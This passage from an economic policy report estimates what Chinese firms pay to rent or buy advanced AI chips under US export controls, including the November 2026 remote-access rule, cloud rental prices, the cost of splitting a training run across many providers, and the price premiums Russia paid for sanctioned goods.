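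The conversion is crude because it assumes that all the power goes to the newest chips, and many of those chips must be used to answer users' requests rather than train models. Goldman's estimate also leaves out data centers in Japan and the Middle East. Still, the conversion suggests that Chinese firms got more computing power by renting than by smuggling, since CNAS's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 was 140,000, most of them presumably older.

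Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what Chinese and Western tenants paid in the same building, so the evidence that renting abroad carried no premium is indirect. Megaspeed bought its servers at ordinary prices, and a landlord with ordinary costs and many competitors has trouble charging tenants of one nationality more. Some tenants, such as Apex, also tied up money in deposits, but a large American tenant might have faced similar terms.

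### Rents inside China

Chinese firms could also rent chips at home, sometimes very cheaply. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States, or $0.75 and $1.25 per chip-hour, a premium of minus 40 percent. The A100 was four years old by then, and its Chinese owners were presumably competing for customers.

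In April 2026, Reuters reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server. At the 7 yuan to the dollar that Reuters used that month, this is about $27,100, or about $4.70 per chip-hour for eight chips over a 30-day month. The figure comes from a single report, and it is the top of a range, so many tenants must have paid less.

The American rate for April was probably around $6 per chip-hour. This estimate is based on an index of B300 rents published by Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the index was $4.55 in late November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. It rose steadily for most of that time. The top Chinese rent was 22 percent below the April estimate and 3 percent above the late November 2025 rate. The index is not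 purely American, because many of the 200-odd cloud companies it tracks operate in Asia.

A B300 server cost 82 percent more to buy in China than in the United States that April, but about the same or less to rent. A buyer in China who had just paid 7 million yuan and rented the server out for 190,000 yuan a month would need 37 months of uninterrupted rent to recover the price. A US buyer who paid $550,000 and charged $6 per chip-hour would need 16 months. Neither figure allows for electricity, staff or idle time.

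Part of the explanation may be that many Chinese lessors had bought earlier, at 4 million yuan, and could recover that in 21 months. The option of renting abroad probably mattered more, because a Chinese company that could use a B300 in Malaysia at the international rate had little reason to pay much more in Shenzhen. If so, rents in China should rise once Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad.

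### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16. As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Its stated aim is to prevent companies from countries of concern from using advanced US chips to train advanced models.

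The main provision requires a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | Smallest number above the threshold |
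|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 chips |
| B200 | 334 chips |
| B300 | 223 chips |
| Racks of 72 B300s | 4 racks |

The limit is low. The 223 B300s would fit in 28 servers, which cost about $17 million at $600,000 each and would rent for about $1.2 million a month at late November's rates. The 249 racks that Apex appears to have rented from Megaspeed's subsidiary would have been about 80 times the limit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a license.

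Dividing a rental between buildings does not necessarily keep it below the limit, because the total includes linked data centers. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked, including over digital connections, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Computing time used by a company outside China can also count toward the total if the company trains models for a Chinese firm or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same applies to a subsidiary outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

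Chip sellers now have to find out who their customers' customers are. They are supposed to obtain the data center's checks on its own customers, including who owns them, and if the data center refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. Obligations continue after the sale, and an operator that later starts renting above the threshold to Chinese companies needs a license even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

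Data centers that already served Chinese tenants above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS reviews applications case by case.

A separate provision requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Singapore cloud company with only European customers therefore needs a license, while a US competitor there does not if its suppliers file the reports. Before the announcement, The Information had reported that the list would also include Norway and South Africa, according to 황.

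The exemption for recommender systems covers software that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the feed of a shopping site. It excludes anything that generates new text, images or code, so it does not help a company training a chatbot. Even for feeds the position is unclear. Katten points out that, under the rule's introduction, operators serving such systems can continue for 90 days and then need a license.

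The new requirement does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The rule itself would still let a Chinese company rent chips in Texas at the ordinary price, though other laws might prevent it or a cautious provider might refuse.

### Rentals that BIS now calls unlicensed

BIS also claims that some of the earlier rentals needed a license. It reads the 2023 rule as requiring one whenever a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS says companies in this position should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

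There are good arguments against BIS here. It had advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale reads that as a sign that BIS thought it needed new authority. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS can reply that the 2023 wording, "for an entity," never depended on who held the chips.

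The dispute affects the premium because a landlord who rented to ByteDance in 2025 had no reason to expect this legal risk and did not charge for it. If BIS penalizes past rentals, or landlords fear that it will, tenants will pay for the risk in future contracts. Under BIS's test, a landlord's exposure depends on each data center's computing power, not on a revenue share like DayOne's.

### Sellers went further than the rule

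The rule allows small rentals and, with a license, large ones. By late November, however, chip sellers were telling cloud companies that they would not supply any chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia had earlier limited Chinese firms to about half of a customer's capacity. In practice, a cloud company that needed new chips could no longer rent any capacity to Chinese firms, even below the rule's threshold of 223 B300s.

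Nvidia's halt on server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries hit data centers that had already borrowed against Chinese rent. It is unclear how long the halt will last. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the license. Banks had based their lending on the expectation that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would be long-term tenants, and Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) lists the loans in trouble:

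| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centers | $6.6 billion | ByteDance, among others | under review |
| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | ByteDance | on hold |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba, among others | one bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | at least one fund declined |

Most of these projects have not collapsed, and a review or a single refusal is weak evidence that a project will. But a lender that sees a tenant as a legal risk will want more interest or more collateral, and the tenant will eventually pay part of the added cost. No source gives the new loan terms.

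### Higher rents in China

The first reports after the rule are consistent with the idea that overseas capacity had been holding down rents in China. According to Freedom Bunker, one reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, as customers who could not buy servers leased them instead. The Shenzhen reseller who had no B300s left to sell had none to rent out either.

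This is a thin basis for a trend, and the reseller's starting level is unknown, so nobody can calculate the premium from it. If the rent were 10 percent above April's, or 209,000 yuan a month, a server bought for 22 million yuan would take almost nine years to pay for itself, longer than it is likely to stay useful. Either rents had already risen steeply between April and November, or buyers at that price wanted something besides rental income. Some may have hoped to resell, and others may have needed the machine on their own premises.

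The purchase price gives a rough idea of how high rents might go. A landlord who pays $3 million for a server and rents it out around the clock for four years has to charge about $11 per chip-hour to recover the hardware cost alone. If Blackwell chips become legal in China sooner, leaving the landlord only two and a half years, the figure is about $17. Those rents would be roughly 50 to 140 percent above Liquid Compute's index, which had fallen to $7.19 by November 24. Landlords who bought in late 2025 would need only about $2 per chip-hour over four years, so they would make very large profits at rents of $11 to $17.

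Chinese companies have other options, which should limit the increase. Freedom Bunker reports that the largest are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Those that stay with Nvidia may accept older chips, and some will apply for licenses. There are no reports yet of BIS granting or refusing one.

### Discounts and cancellations elsewhere

Chinese customers canceled or postponed reservations for overseas capacity, and some server sellers offered discounts and quicker delivery, according to a report by The Information that Freedom Bunker cited from a Goldman Sachs note. The thousands of B300s that CNBC reported on offer outside China had been meant for data centers with Chinese tenants, according to Leon in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian cloud companies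 with spare capacity were trying to "broker it into the US."

The published price changes vary a great deal:

| Price | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Compute index, B300 per chip-hour | $7.72, end of October | $7.19, November 24 | −7% |
| SpaceX, short-term rental of small B200 and B300 clusters, per chip-hour | $15 to $15.50 | $10 to $12 | about −28% |
| Multiyear rates for some advanced chips, The Information | not given | not given | −30% to −40% |
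| B300 rents in China, one reseller | not given | not given | nearly +10% |

The Liquid Compute figure is the best documented, but the rule may not have caused all of the 7 percent drop. Jain said that the index had already fallen during October, before BIS published anything. Reuters also reported that Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were rushing to secure overseas capacity in the days before the announcement, which probably raised prices briefly. The price of $7.19 per chip-hour is still 58 percent higher than it was for the same chip a year earlier.

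SpaceX may have cut its price for reasons unrelated to Malaysia. Freedom Bunker links the cut to reports that Anthropic had returned 50,000 H200s, which would have left a large American provider with idle capacity. SpaceX also had more room to cut because its price started at twice the index.

### How large the glut is

The sharpest disagreement is over whether these discounts affect only providers that lost Chinese customers or are the start of a wider fall in the price of computing power.

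Goldman Sachs takes the first view. It describes a temporary glut, with high-end chips moving from Chinese tenants to buyers who comply with the rule, while Nvidia's chips remain scarce overall. In one note, it adds that no rental index on Bloomberg's terminals had fallen. An expert JPMorgan consulted saw no sign that new chips were pushing down rents for older ones.

The main evidence for a wider fall is The Information's report of a 30 to 40 percent drop. A drop that large in a few weeks is hard to dismiss, but it concerns multiyear contracts for some chips, and the weakness seems to be concentrated in Southeast Asia and the resale market. It is also compatible with the index's 7 percent fall, which would result if a fifth of the companies in the index cut their rates by 35 percent and the others left theirs unchanged. Goldman attributes about the same share of Southeast Asian data center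 demand to Chinese AI work, although the index covers a much wider area and mostly reflects shorter rentals.

The amount of hardware for sale also looks small so far. If "thousands" of B300s means three to five thousand, that is 1 or 2 percent of the 270,000 to 390,000 chips behind Goldman's estimate. The rest are presumably still in use by tenants, who can stay until mid-February, or idle under contracts that somebody is still paying for. Much more capacity could come onto the market when the deadline passes, but all of it together, at 670,000 to 980,000 H100e, would be about half the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025. American developers that have been short of chips for years could probably absorb it.

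Most of the people describing the glut have a financial interest in it. Jain's startup earns money when computing time changes hands, and the banks write their notes for clients who trade the shares. The companies renting out the capacity have said little publicly. The evidence shows at most that buyers outside China could easily find B300 capacity in Southeast Asia in late November, at a discount of a few percent to perhaps a third, and that Chinese companies could not rent the same machines in any quantity without a license.

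## Splitting a rental among many cloud providers

A single rental of 165,000 H100s would be among the largest in the world, and the cloud provider would know roughly what it was for. A developer could instead rent the same computing power in small amounts from many providers, each of which would see only its own share. Nobody seems to have reported a frontier-scale run rented this way, so its cost has to be calculated from published rental prices. Whether enough chips are available matters more than the hourly price.

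### Rents by type of offer

Large clouds such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips alongside many other services. Specialist clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out little else, and marketplaces list other companies' spare machines. Customers also choose how long to commit. An on-demand machine costs a fixed hourly rate for as long as the customer keeps it. A spot machine is usually cheaper, but the provider can take it back at short notice. Under a contract, the provider reserves machines for up to about five years, and the customer often pays part of the rent in advance.

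*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collects posted prices from 75 providers. In early November, the median on-demand price per chip-hour was $3.92 for an H100, $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. Reserved chips were cheaper, at $3.26 for an H100 and $5.02 for a B300. Spot prices were about 46 percent below the same provider's on-demand prices.

Prices vary widely around these medians. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s at prices from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds to $12.29 at large clouds. Google's list price was $11.06. Amazon also sells prepaid blocks of H100 time, at $5.97 per chip-hour in October 2026, according to an updated edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

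Customers can pay much less than the posted price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October price of $2.74 for completed rentals at specialist clouds with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised listings, which is 29 percent higher. The table compares the different offers, and its spot row applies Sarı's typical discount to the on-demand medians.

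| Offer, dollars per chip-hour | Date (2026) | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, estimated | November | 2.10 | 4.30 | 5.10 |
| One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | April | 2.10 to 2.70 | not given | not given |
| Completed rentals, EconoTimes | October | 2.74 | not given | not given |
| Reserved, mixed terms, Sarı | November | 3.26 | not given | 5.02 |
| On demand, Sarı | November | 3.92 | 7.99 | 9.32 |
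| Amazon prepaid block, IntuitionLabs | October | 5.97 | not given | not given |
| Google on demand, IntuitionLabs | July | 11.06 | not given | not given |

The one-year prices come from the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that surveys buyers and sellers, and cover the middle half of the quotes it collected. They are seven months older than Sarı's figures, and rents rose over much of 2026, so part of the gap between the contract and on-demand rows comes from the difference in dates.

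A Blackwell chip such as the B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a reserved B300 costs about $2.00 per H100e-hour, well below a reserved H100. On demand, the B300 costs about $3.70 per H100e-hour, only slightly less than the H100 at $3.92. Buyers who can commit to newer chips therefore pay much less for computing power than those who rent by the hour.

Public price data is best for short rentals. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, but only for on-demand and interruptible service. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most of the market consists of privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, whose prices rarely appear in public databases. A buyer of many small, short rentals would therefore be using the part of the market where prices are easiest to see.

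### Flexibility and reliability

An on-demand price includes compensation for the risk that the machine will stand empty after the customer leaves. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January 2026, while one-year contracts cost $1.50 to $2.05. At the midpoints of those ranges, customers paid about 46 percent more to avoid a one-year commitment.

Renting on demand is cheaper than a one-year contract for a run of 100 days. If Sarı's reserved price of $3.26 an hour applied to a one-year contract, a single H100 would cost about $28,600 for the year. The same chip on demand for 100 days would cost $9,400. The contract is cheaper only if the developer has more than about 300 days of work for the chip. A leading developer probably has that much, because its experiments use more computing time than its final runs. A developer that wants the chips for one secret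 run will have to pay the short-term rate because it has too little work to justify the contract.

Spot machines cost less because the customer accepts interruptions. Training software saves its progress regularly, so an interruption loses only the work since the last save plus the time to restart. If the provider took back each piece once every 100 days on average, a run on 220 pieces would have about 2.2 interruptions a day. If each one stopped the whole run for an hour, the run would lose 9 percent of its time. Spot chips would still be much cheaper than on-demand ones, and would lose their advantage only if each interruption stopped the run for about five hours.

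Spot prices also rise when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot B200s, far above Sarı's on-demand median for November. A developer that planned a long run on cheap spot capacity could see the price triple halfway through.

The higher prices at large clouds are harder to break down. Offers for the same chips differ in storage, networking, location and terms of service, and Sarı's index does not include separate prices for these.

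### Single servers and connected clusters

A training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must combine their results after every step. Within a server, eight chips exchange data over very fast direct links. A training cluster adds a dedicated high-speed network between the servers, and without it the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other servers.

The network connecting the chips does not seem to raise the cost per chip much as small clusters grow. When SemiAnalysis published its *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, the most common clusters at specialist clouds had 256 to 2,048 chips, and the cost of building them rose in proportion to the number of chips. A connected cluster of 750 H100s should therefore cost its owner about as much per chip as one of 256.

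Cloud providers charge large customers lower rents because they would rather deal with one large customer than with dozens of small ones. According to SemiAnalysis, a large deal takes less sales effort for the same revenue, and a long contract with a strong customer helps the provider borrow cheaply.

SpaceX's November price cut suggests how large the bulk discount can be. The new rate for small Blackwell clusters, $10 to $12 an hour, is closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google pay, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) describes the new rate as equal to the bulk rate. If the bulk rate was already $10 to $12 before the cut, small customers had been paying $15 to $15.50, or 25 to 55 percent more.

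Since then the gap may have reversed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents for large, fully connected training clusters are rising, sometimes steeply, while rents for fewer than about 5,000 chips are falling. He was defending a price cut at the time and has clusters of both sizes to rent out, so his claim is weak evidence. But the November rule left a lot of capacity in Southeast Asia without tenants, and it makes sense that unwanted capacity would be sold off in small lots.

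A more direct comparison is with the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is reportedly giving up, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Sarı's median for a single H200 on demand is $4.61, and the price tracker Ornn reports $6.53 for actual H200 rentals. Renting H200s in small pieces therefore costs somewhere between 8 percent less and 31 percent more than SpaceX's offer.

The top of that range is far below the premium on smuggled B300 servers, which was about 150 percent in December even against the most expensive US listing. Small customers in general also pay a premium in that range, including startups that openly rent 64 chips for a month.

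### The 220 pieces

Take a piece of 750 H100s, which comes to almost 12 million TPP, the level at which the November rule on rentals to Chinese companies starts to apply. Under the assumptions of the reference run, it supplies:

750 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.3e24 operations in 100 days

5e26 ÷ 2.27e24 ≈ 220 pieces

Each piece uses 1.8 million chip-hours. The rent depends on the offer:

| H100 rate per hour | Rent for one piece | Rent for 220 pieces |
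|---|---|---|
| $2.10, spot | $3.8M | $0.83B |
| $2.74, completed rentals | $4.9M | $1.09B |
| $3.92, on demand | $7.1M | $1.55B |
| $5.97, Amazon prepaid block | $10.7M | $2.36B |

The cheapest and most expensive rows differ by about $1.5 billion, which may not stop a company trying to train a frontier model. Finding 220 separate rentals is harder than paying the difference.

There may not be enough providers to split the rental into small pieces. One piece from each of Sarı's 75 providers would supply only a third of the run. Liquid Compute's index covers a little over 200 cloud companies, so the buyer would need a piece from nearly all of them, and many would have nothing to rent. On November 5, Sarı could confirm that 30 percent of H100 listings were available, against 15 percent for the B200 and 10 percent for the B300. These percentages count catalog entries, not chips, and the status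 of some other listings was unknown. If 30 percent of 200 providers had H100s free, each of those 60 would have to supply about 2,750 chips, which is more than the largest of the common cluster sizes, so the pieces would no longer be small.

The buyer would have done worse in the spring, when SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip and that some of the biggest specialist clouds had stopped renting out single servers. Half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none, and a piece of 750 chips is almost 12 times as large. By July only a few specialist clouds still offered one-year rentals, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), and some wanted the entire rent in advance.

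The rental market loosened in November 2026. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24, according to *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese NOWnews article on reporting by The Information. At one trading event for chip rental contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. A buyer looking for 220 pieces of a split rental would have found more of them in late November than at any earlier time that year, though much of the spare capacity was in the region that US officials were scrutinizing most closely.

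King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100e are commercially available to rent worldwide, excluding the capacity that American frontier developers use. The reference run would need less than 2 percent of that. But the estimate includes chips that customers are already renting. If 2 percent were free at a given moment, the buyer would need to rent almost all of those 180,000 H100e at once.

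A buyer who finds only half the pieces can still finish the run in 200 days. The number of chip-hours stays the same, and so does the total rent if prices hold. But the delay could matter more than a few hundred million dollars to a developer whose competitors improve their models every few months.

Splitting the rental into many contracts adds little to the bill directly. If negotiating and setting up each contract cost $50,000, an invented figure, 220 of them would cost $11 million, or 0.7 percent of the on-demand rent. The bigger problem is that each additional provider might cancel, go bankrupt or ask questions. If each contract had a 99 percent chance of lasting 100 days without trouble, and the contracts failed independently, the chance that all 220 would last would be 11 percent. Likewise, if each provider independently had a 1 percent chance of finding out what the renter is doing,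 the chance that at least one would find out would be 89 percent.

Splitting a rental protects the deposit better than renting through one large intermediary, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex did with Megaspeed. A customer that rents equally from 220 providers loses less than half a percent of its capacity if it loses one of them. Whether the training run can continue without that capacity depends on how the developer designed it.

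### How the law adds up the pieces

Splitting a run makes each rental smaller, but most of the rules are based on the run's total computation. The fifth piece would take the run past the EU's 1e25-operation threshold for notifying the European Commission, and the 45th would take it past the 1e26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. These laws apply to the model, regardless of where the chips were. A developer that used 220 cloud providers and filed nothing would break the same rule as one that used a single data center, and would pay more for the computing.

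The November rule on rentals to Chinese companies applies instead to the data center's total. A building that already has a Chinese tenant with 400 H100s would exceed 12 million TPP if it supplied a second with 750. The rule also counts linked data centers together, and the pieces of a single training run have to be linked, so the 220 pieces would add up to about 220 times the limit.

These totals give a buyer who splits a rental little reason to pay the higher hourly price. Splitting saves money only if cloud providers and authorities fail to connect the separate rentals, and nobody has published an estimate of what that chance is worth.

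### Slow links as extra rent

The 220-piece calculation leaves out the performance lost by putting the pieces in different buildings. Links between data centers carry far less data than the network inside a cluster, so chips must either wait for each other or combine their results less often. Some training methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before sharing its updates to the model. These methods greatly reduce the traffic, but training still works less well than it would in a single cluster.

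In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 eight-chip servers at a time, spread over three continents. It reported that the chips were computing 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when all the servers were in the United States. Communication took up most of the remaining time.

A developer also pays rent for the idle time. At 96 percent efficiency, the reference run would need about 230 pieces instead of 220, and on-demand rent would rise from $1.55 billion to $1.62 billion. At 83 percent, it would need about 265 pieces, and rent would rise to $1.87 billion. This overhead of 4 to 20 percent is about as large as the premium for small H200 rentals.

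Besides leaving chips idle, splitting the run may require more operations to produce an equally good model, because training can make less progress per operation when groups of chips share results less often. If the run needed 20 percent more operations, an assumed figure, the two effects together would add 45 percent at 83 percent utilization and bring the total to about 320 pieces and $2.2 billion.

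The INTELLECT-1 figures may not hold at this scale. The run took about 6e22 operations, using the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. That is about 1/8,000 as many as the reference run. It also used at most 112 chips, and a frontier model would be far larger, with more data to exchange at every synchronization. A developer could buy faster links between its sites, but those would add costs and contracts.

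## Russia's purchases of controlled electronics

Economists can measure the premiums Russia pays using customs records, which cover a whole trade, whereas a dealer's quote covers one server and may be false. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and other countries banned exports of many technologies to it. China, Turkey and most other emerging economies did not, so companies there kept selling to Russia and filling in customs forms. Several research groups have compared the prices on those forms with what other countries pay. Their estimates range from under 5 percent to about 300 percent, mostly because they compare different things.

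### Turning customs records into prices

A customs form states the value of a shipment and its quantity, in items or kilograms. Dividing the value by the quantity gives the unit value, which serves as the price. Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reports an example from the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT). Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76 percent while the quantity fell 13 percent:

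1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02

The unit price therefore doubled. Calculating the premium also requires a baseline, usually the unit value of the same goods sold to other countries.

Price comparisons for "the same goods" are unreliable because customs categories are broad. A single code covers all kinds of processors and controllers. As an invented example, suppose Russia buys ten chips under one code, nine at $2 and one at $20, for an average of $3.80. If it later buys five of each, the average is $11. The unit value, or average price per chip, has risen 189 percent although the price of each type of chip is unchanged.

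A switch to cheaper suppliers can also hide a premium. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) used data on 4,646 product categories and found that in 2021 Russia paid 78 percent more for goods from the countries that later imposed sanctions than for goods in the same categories from elsewhere. When Russia switched to the cheaper suppliers, its average import price rose 15.7 percent in one quarter of 2022. But its prewar basket of goods, bought from the same countries as before, would have cost over 50 percent more at the 2022 peak and about 20 percent more after that.

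Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, so researchers such as Korhonen and Simola (2024) use its partners' export records, known as mirror statistics. These can be unreliable because some exporters have a reason to file false records. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, found that some sanctioned goods had probably been declared as similar but exempt products, and that some shipments to Russia's neighbors never arrived there.

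### Four estimates of the premium

According to BOFIT, the price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for a control group. Press accounts differ on what the control group was. Ma describes it as sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries, while The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes it as similar goods shipped to other countries. The second version is more plausible, since Ma also reports that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods sold to Russia rose 25 to 55 percent relative to other exports. On that version, prices for Russia rose about 72 percent relative to prices for other customers.

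The BOFIT economist Simola (2026) gives a lower figure in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, a summary of this research. Prices of sanctioned goods from China rose 40 to 60 percent more than prices of other products. This comparison excludes factors that raised the price of all Russian imports, such as payment problems. Goods from Central Asia doubled in price.

Emlinger and Lefebvre, of the French research institute CEPII, compared what Russia and other buyers paid for the same products from the same countries from 2020 to June 2024. The prices Russia paid rose 13 percent on average after it invaded Ukraine, and 122 percent for strategic goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia. Strategic goods are the electronics, bearings and machine tools that Western governments consider most useful to Russia's arms industry.

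The 122 percent increase reflects two changes: exporters raised their own prices by about 45 percent, and the gap between the price the exporter declared and the price at the Russian border grew by about 53 percent. Emlinger and Lefebvre treat the gap as freight and insurance. Freight can hardly cost that much for small, valuable chips, so part of the gap may be a middleman's markup or an inaccurate declaration. Across the full set of products, freight explains little of the increase, which Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute mainly to higher profit margins.

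The highest estimate, from the Kyiv School of Economics, is that Russia paid China about 300 percent more than China's other customers did in 2025. It appears in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), which covers 50 types of war-critical goods that are also Emlinger and Lefebvre's strategic goods. The same study estimates that the premium Russia paid across all its suppliers, relative to the world price, was below 50 percent for most of the war.

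Both results can be true because Chinese goods are often cheap. If a Chinese part sells for $1 in most countries, similar parts sell for $3 worldwide, and Russia pays $4, the premium is 300 percent against the Chinese price and 33 percent against the world price. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their conclusions depend heavily on choices such as which price to compare against. They also cap extreme prices and weight their averages by quantity, so a large shipment of cheap components counts for far more than a few expensive machines.

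The strictest comparison gives the smallest premium. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses confidential Turkish customs data for 2021 to 2023 to compare each company's price for a product in Russia with its price for the same product elsewhere. Turkish exports to Russia rose about 33 percent relative to exports to other countries, but prices rose only 3.5 percent, and 4.7 percent for sanctioned goods. A second method, designed to remove changes in the companies' costs, gave almost the same result, so the price increase was probably profit.

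| Study | Goods | Period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOFIT, reported by The Moscow Times | Export-controlled goods from China | 2021–2024 | Similar goods sold to other countries | 87% rise against 9% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods from countries without sanctions | 2020 to June 2024 | Same product and origin, sold elsewhere | 122% rise |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | 50 war-critical types, from China | 2025 | China's other customers | about 300% premium |
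| Risinger and Hilgenstock | The same types, all suppliers | Most of the war | World price | under 50% premium |
| Corsetti and colleagues | Sanctioned goods from Turkey, without re-exports | 2021–2023 | Same company's sales of the product elsewhere | 4.7% rise |

Some of these results are changes in Russia's relative price since before the war, and others are the size of the premium. If Russia paid a 50 percent premium in 2021 and its relative price then doubled, the increase in relative price is 100 percent but the premium is 200 percent. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the goods or ordered smaller quantities.

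Corsetti and colleagues' method largely rules out a change in the mix as an explanation, but it also leaves out the sellers most like chip smugglers. It can measure a price change only if the company sold the product to Russia before the invasion, and more than 8,000 Turkish companies started exporting to Russia afterward. The baseline also excludes foreign goods that Turkish traders resold. The 4.7 percent is therefore good evidence that established exporters raised their prices little, but weak evidence of what new middlemen charged.

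Some of the extra cost doesn't appear in unit prices. Among companies that sold to Russia both before and after the invasion, the share of exports paid for in advance rose by 6.4 percentage points, from a pre-war average of 18 percent across their markets. A Russian buyer who pays months early bears the financing cost and the risk that the goods never arrive, as Chinese buyers of smuggled servers do.

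### Prices and volumes as trade moved

The total value of Russia's imports of the 50 war-critical types of goods fell by more than half after the export bans and stayed low for an extended period, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to around 75–85 percent. For a much broader group of goods with both civilian and military uses, Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russian imports rose from $37.8 billion in 2021 to $52.9 billion in 2023. That 40 percent increase is in dollars, so higher prices must account for some of it.

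Apart from a brief spike at the start of the sanctions, China's premium did not increase until 2023, when Chinese companies began selling Russia much more of these goods. It then quickly doubled. Russia was buying more from China because it had lost its other suppliers, so it did not get the discount a large customer usually gets. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, likewise concludes that the bans gave the remaining exporters more market power.

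The premium that Russia paid China did not rise right away after President Biden authorized sanctions, in December 2023, on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. By contrast, the price of a B300 server in China rose by about three-quarters in the weeks around the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

Unlike with most goods, Hong Kong traders rather than Chinese suppliers replaced the lost Western volumes of processors. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these chips were still Western products, shipped indirectly. CNAS cites a Nikkei Asia analysis of customs data in which shipments of US chips from China to Russia grew from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022.

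Resale through a third country did not clearly add to the price. Emlinger and Lefebvre looked for products that countries such as Armenia and Uzbekistan bought from sanctioning countries and resold to Russia. The declared export prices of those products rose about 5 percent, compared with 27 percent for other products. The estimate for strategic goods is too uncertain to tell whether they were an exception.

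The pressure may be easing. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that the premium Russia pays all its suppliers seems to have declined in recent months, though they want to investigate further. China's exports to Russia grew by over 20 percent in the first half of 2026 after contracting in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026). That total includes all goods, so it is weak evidence about chips.

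### AI servers shipped from India

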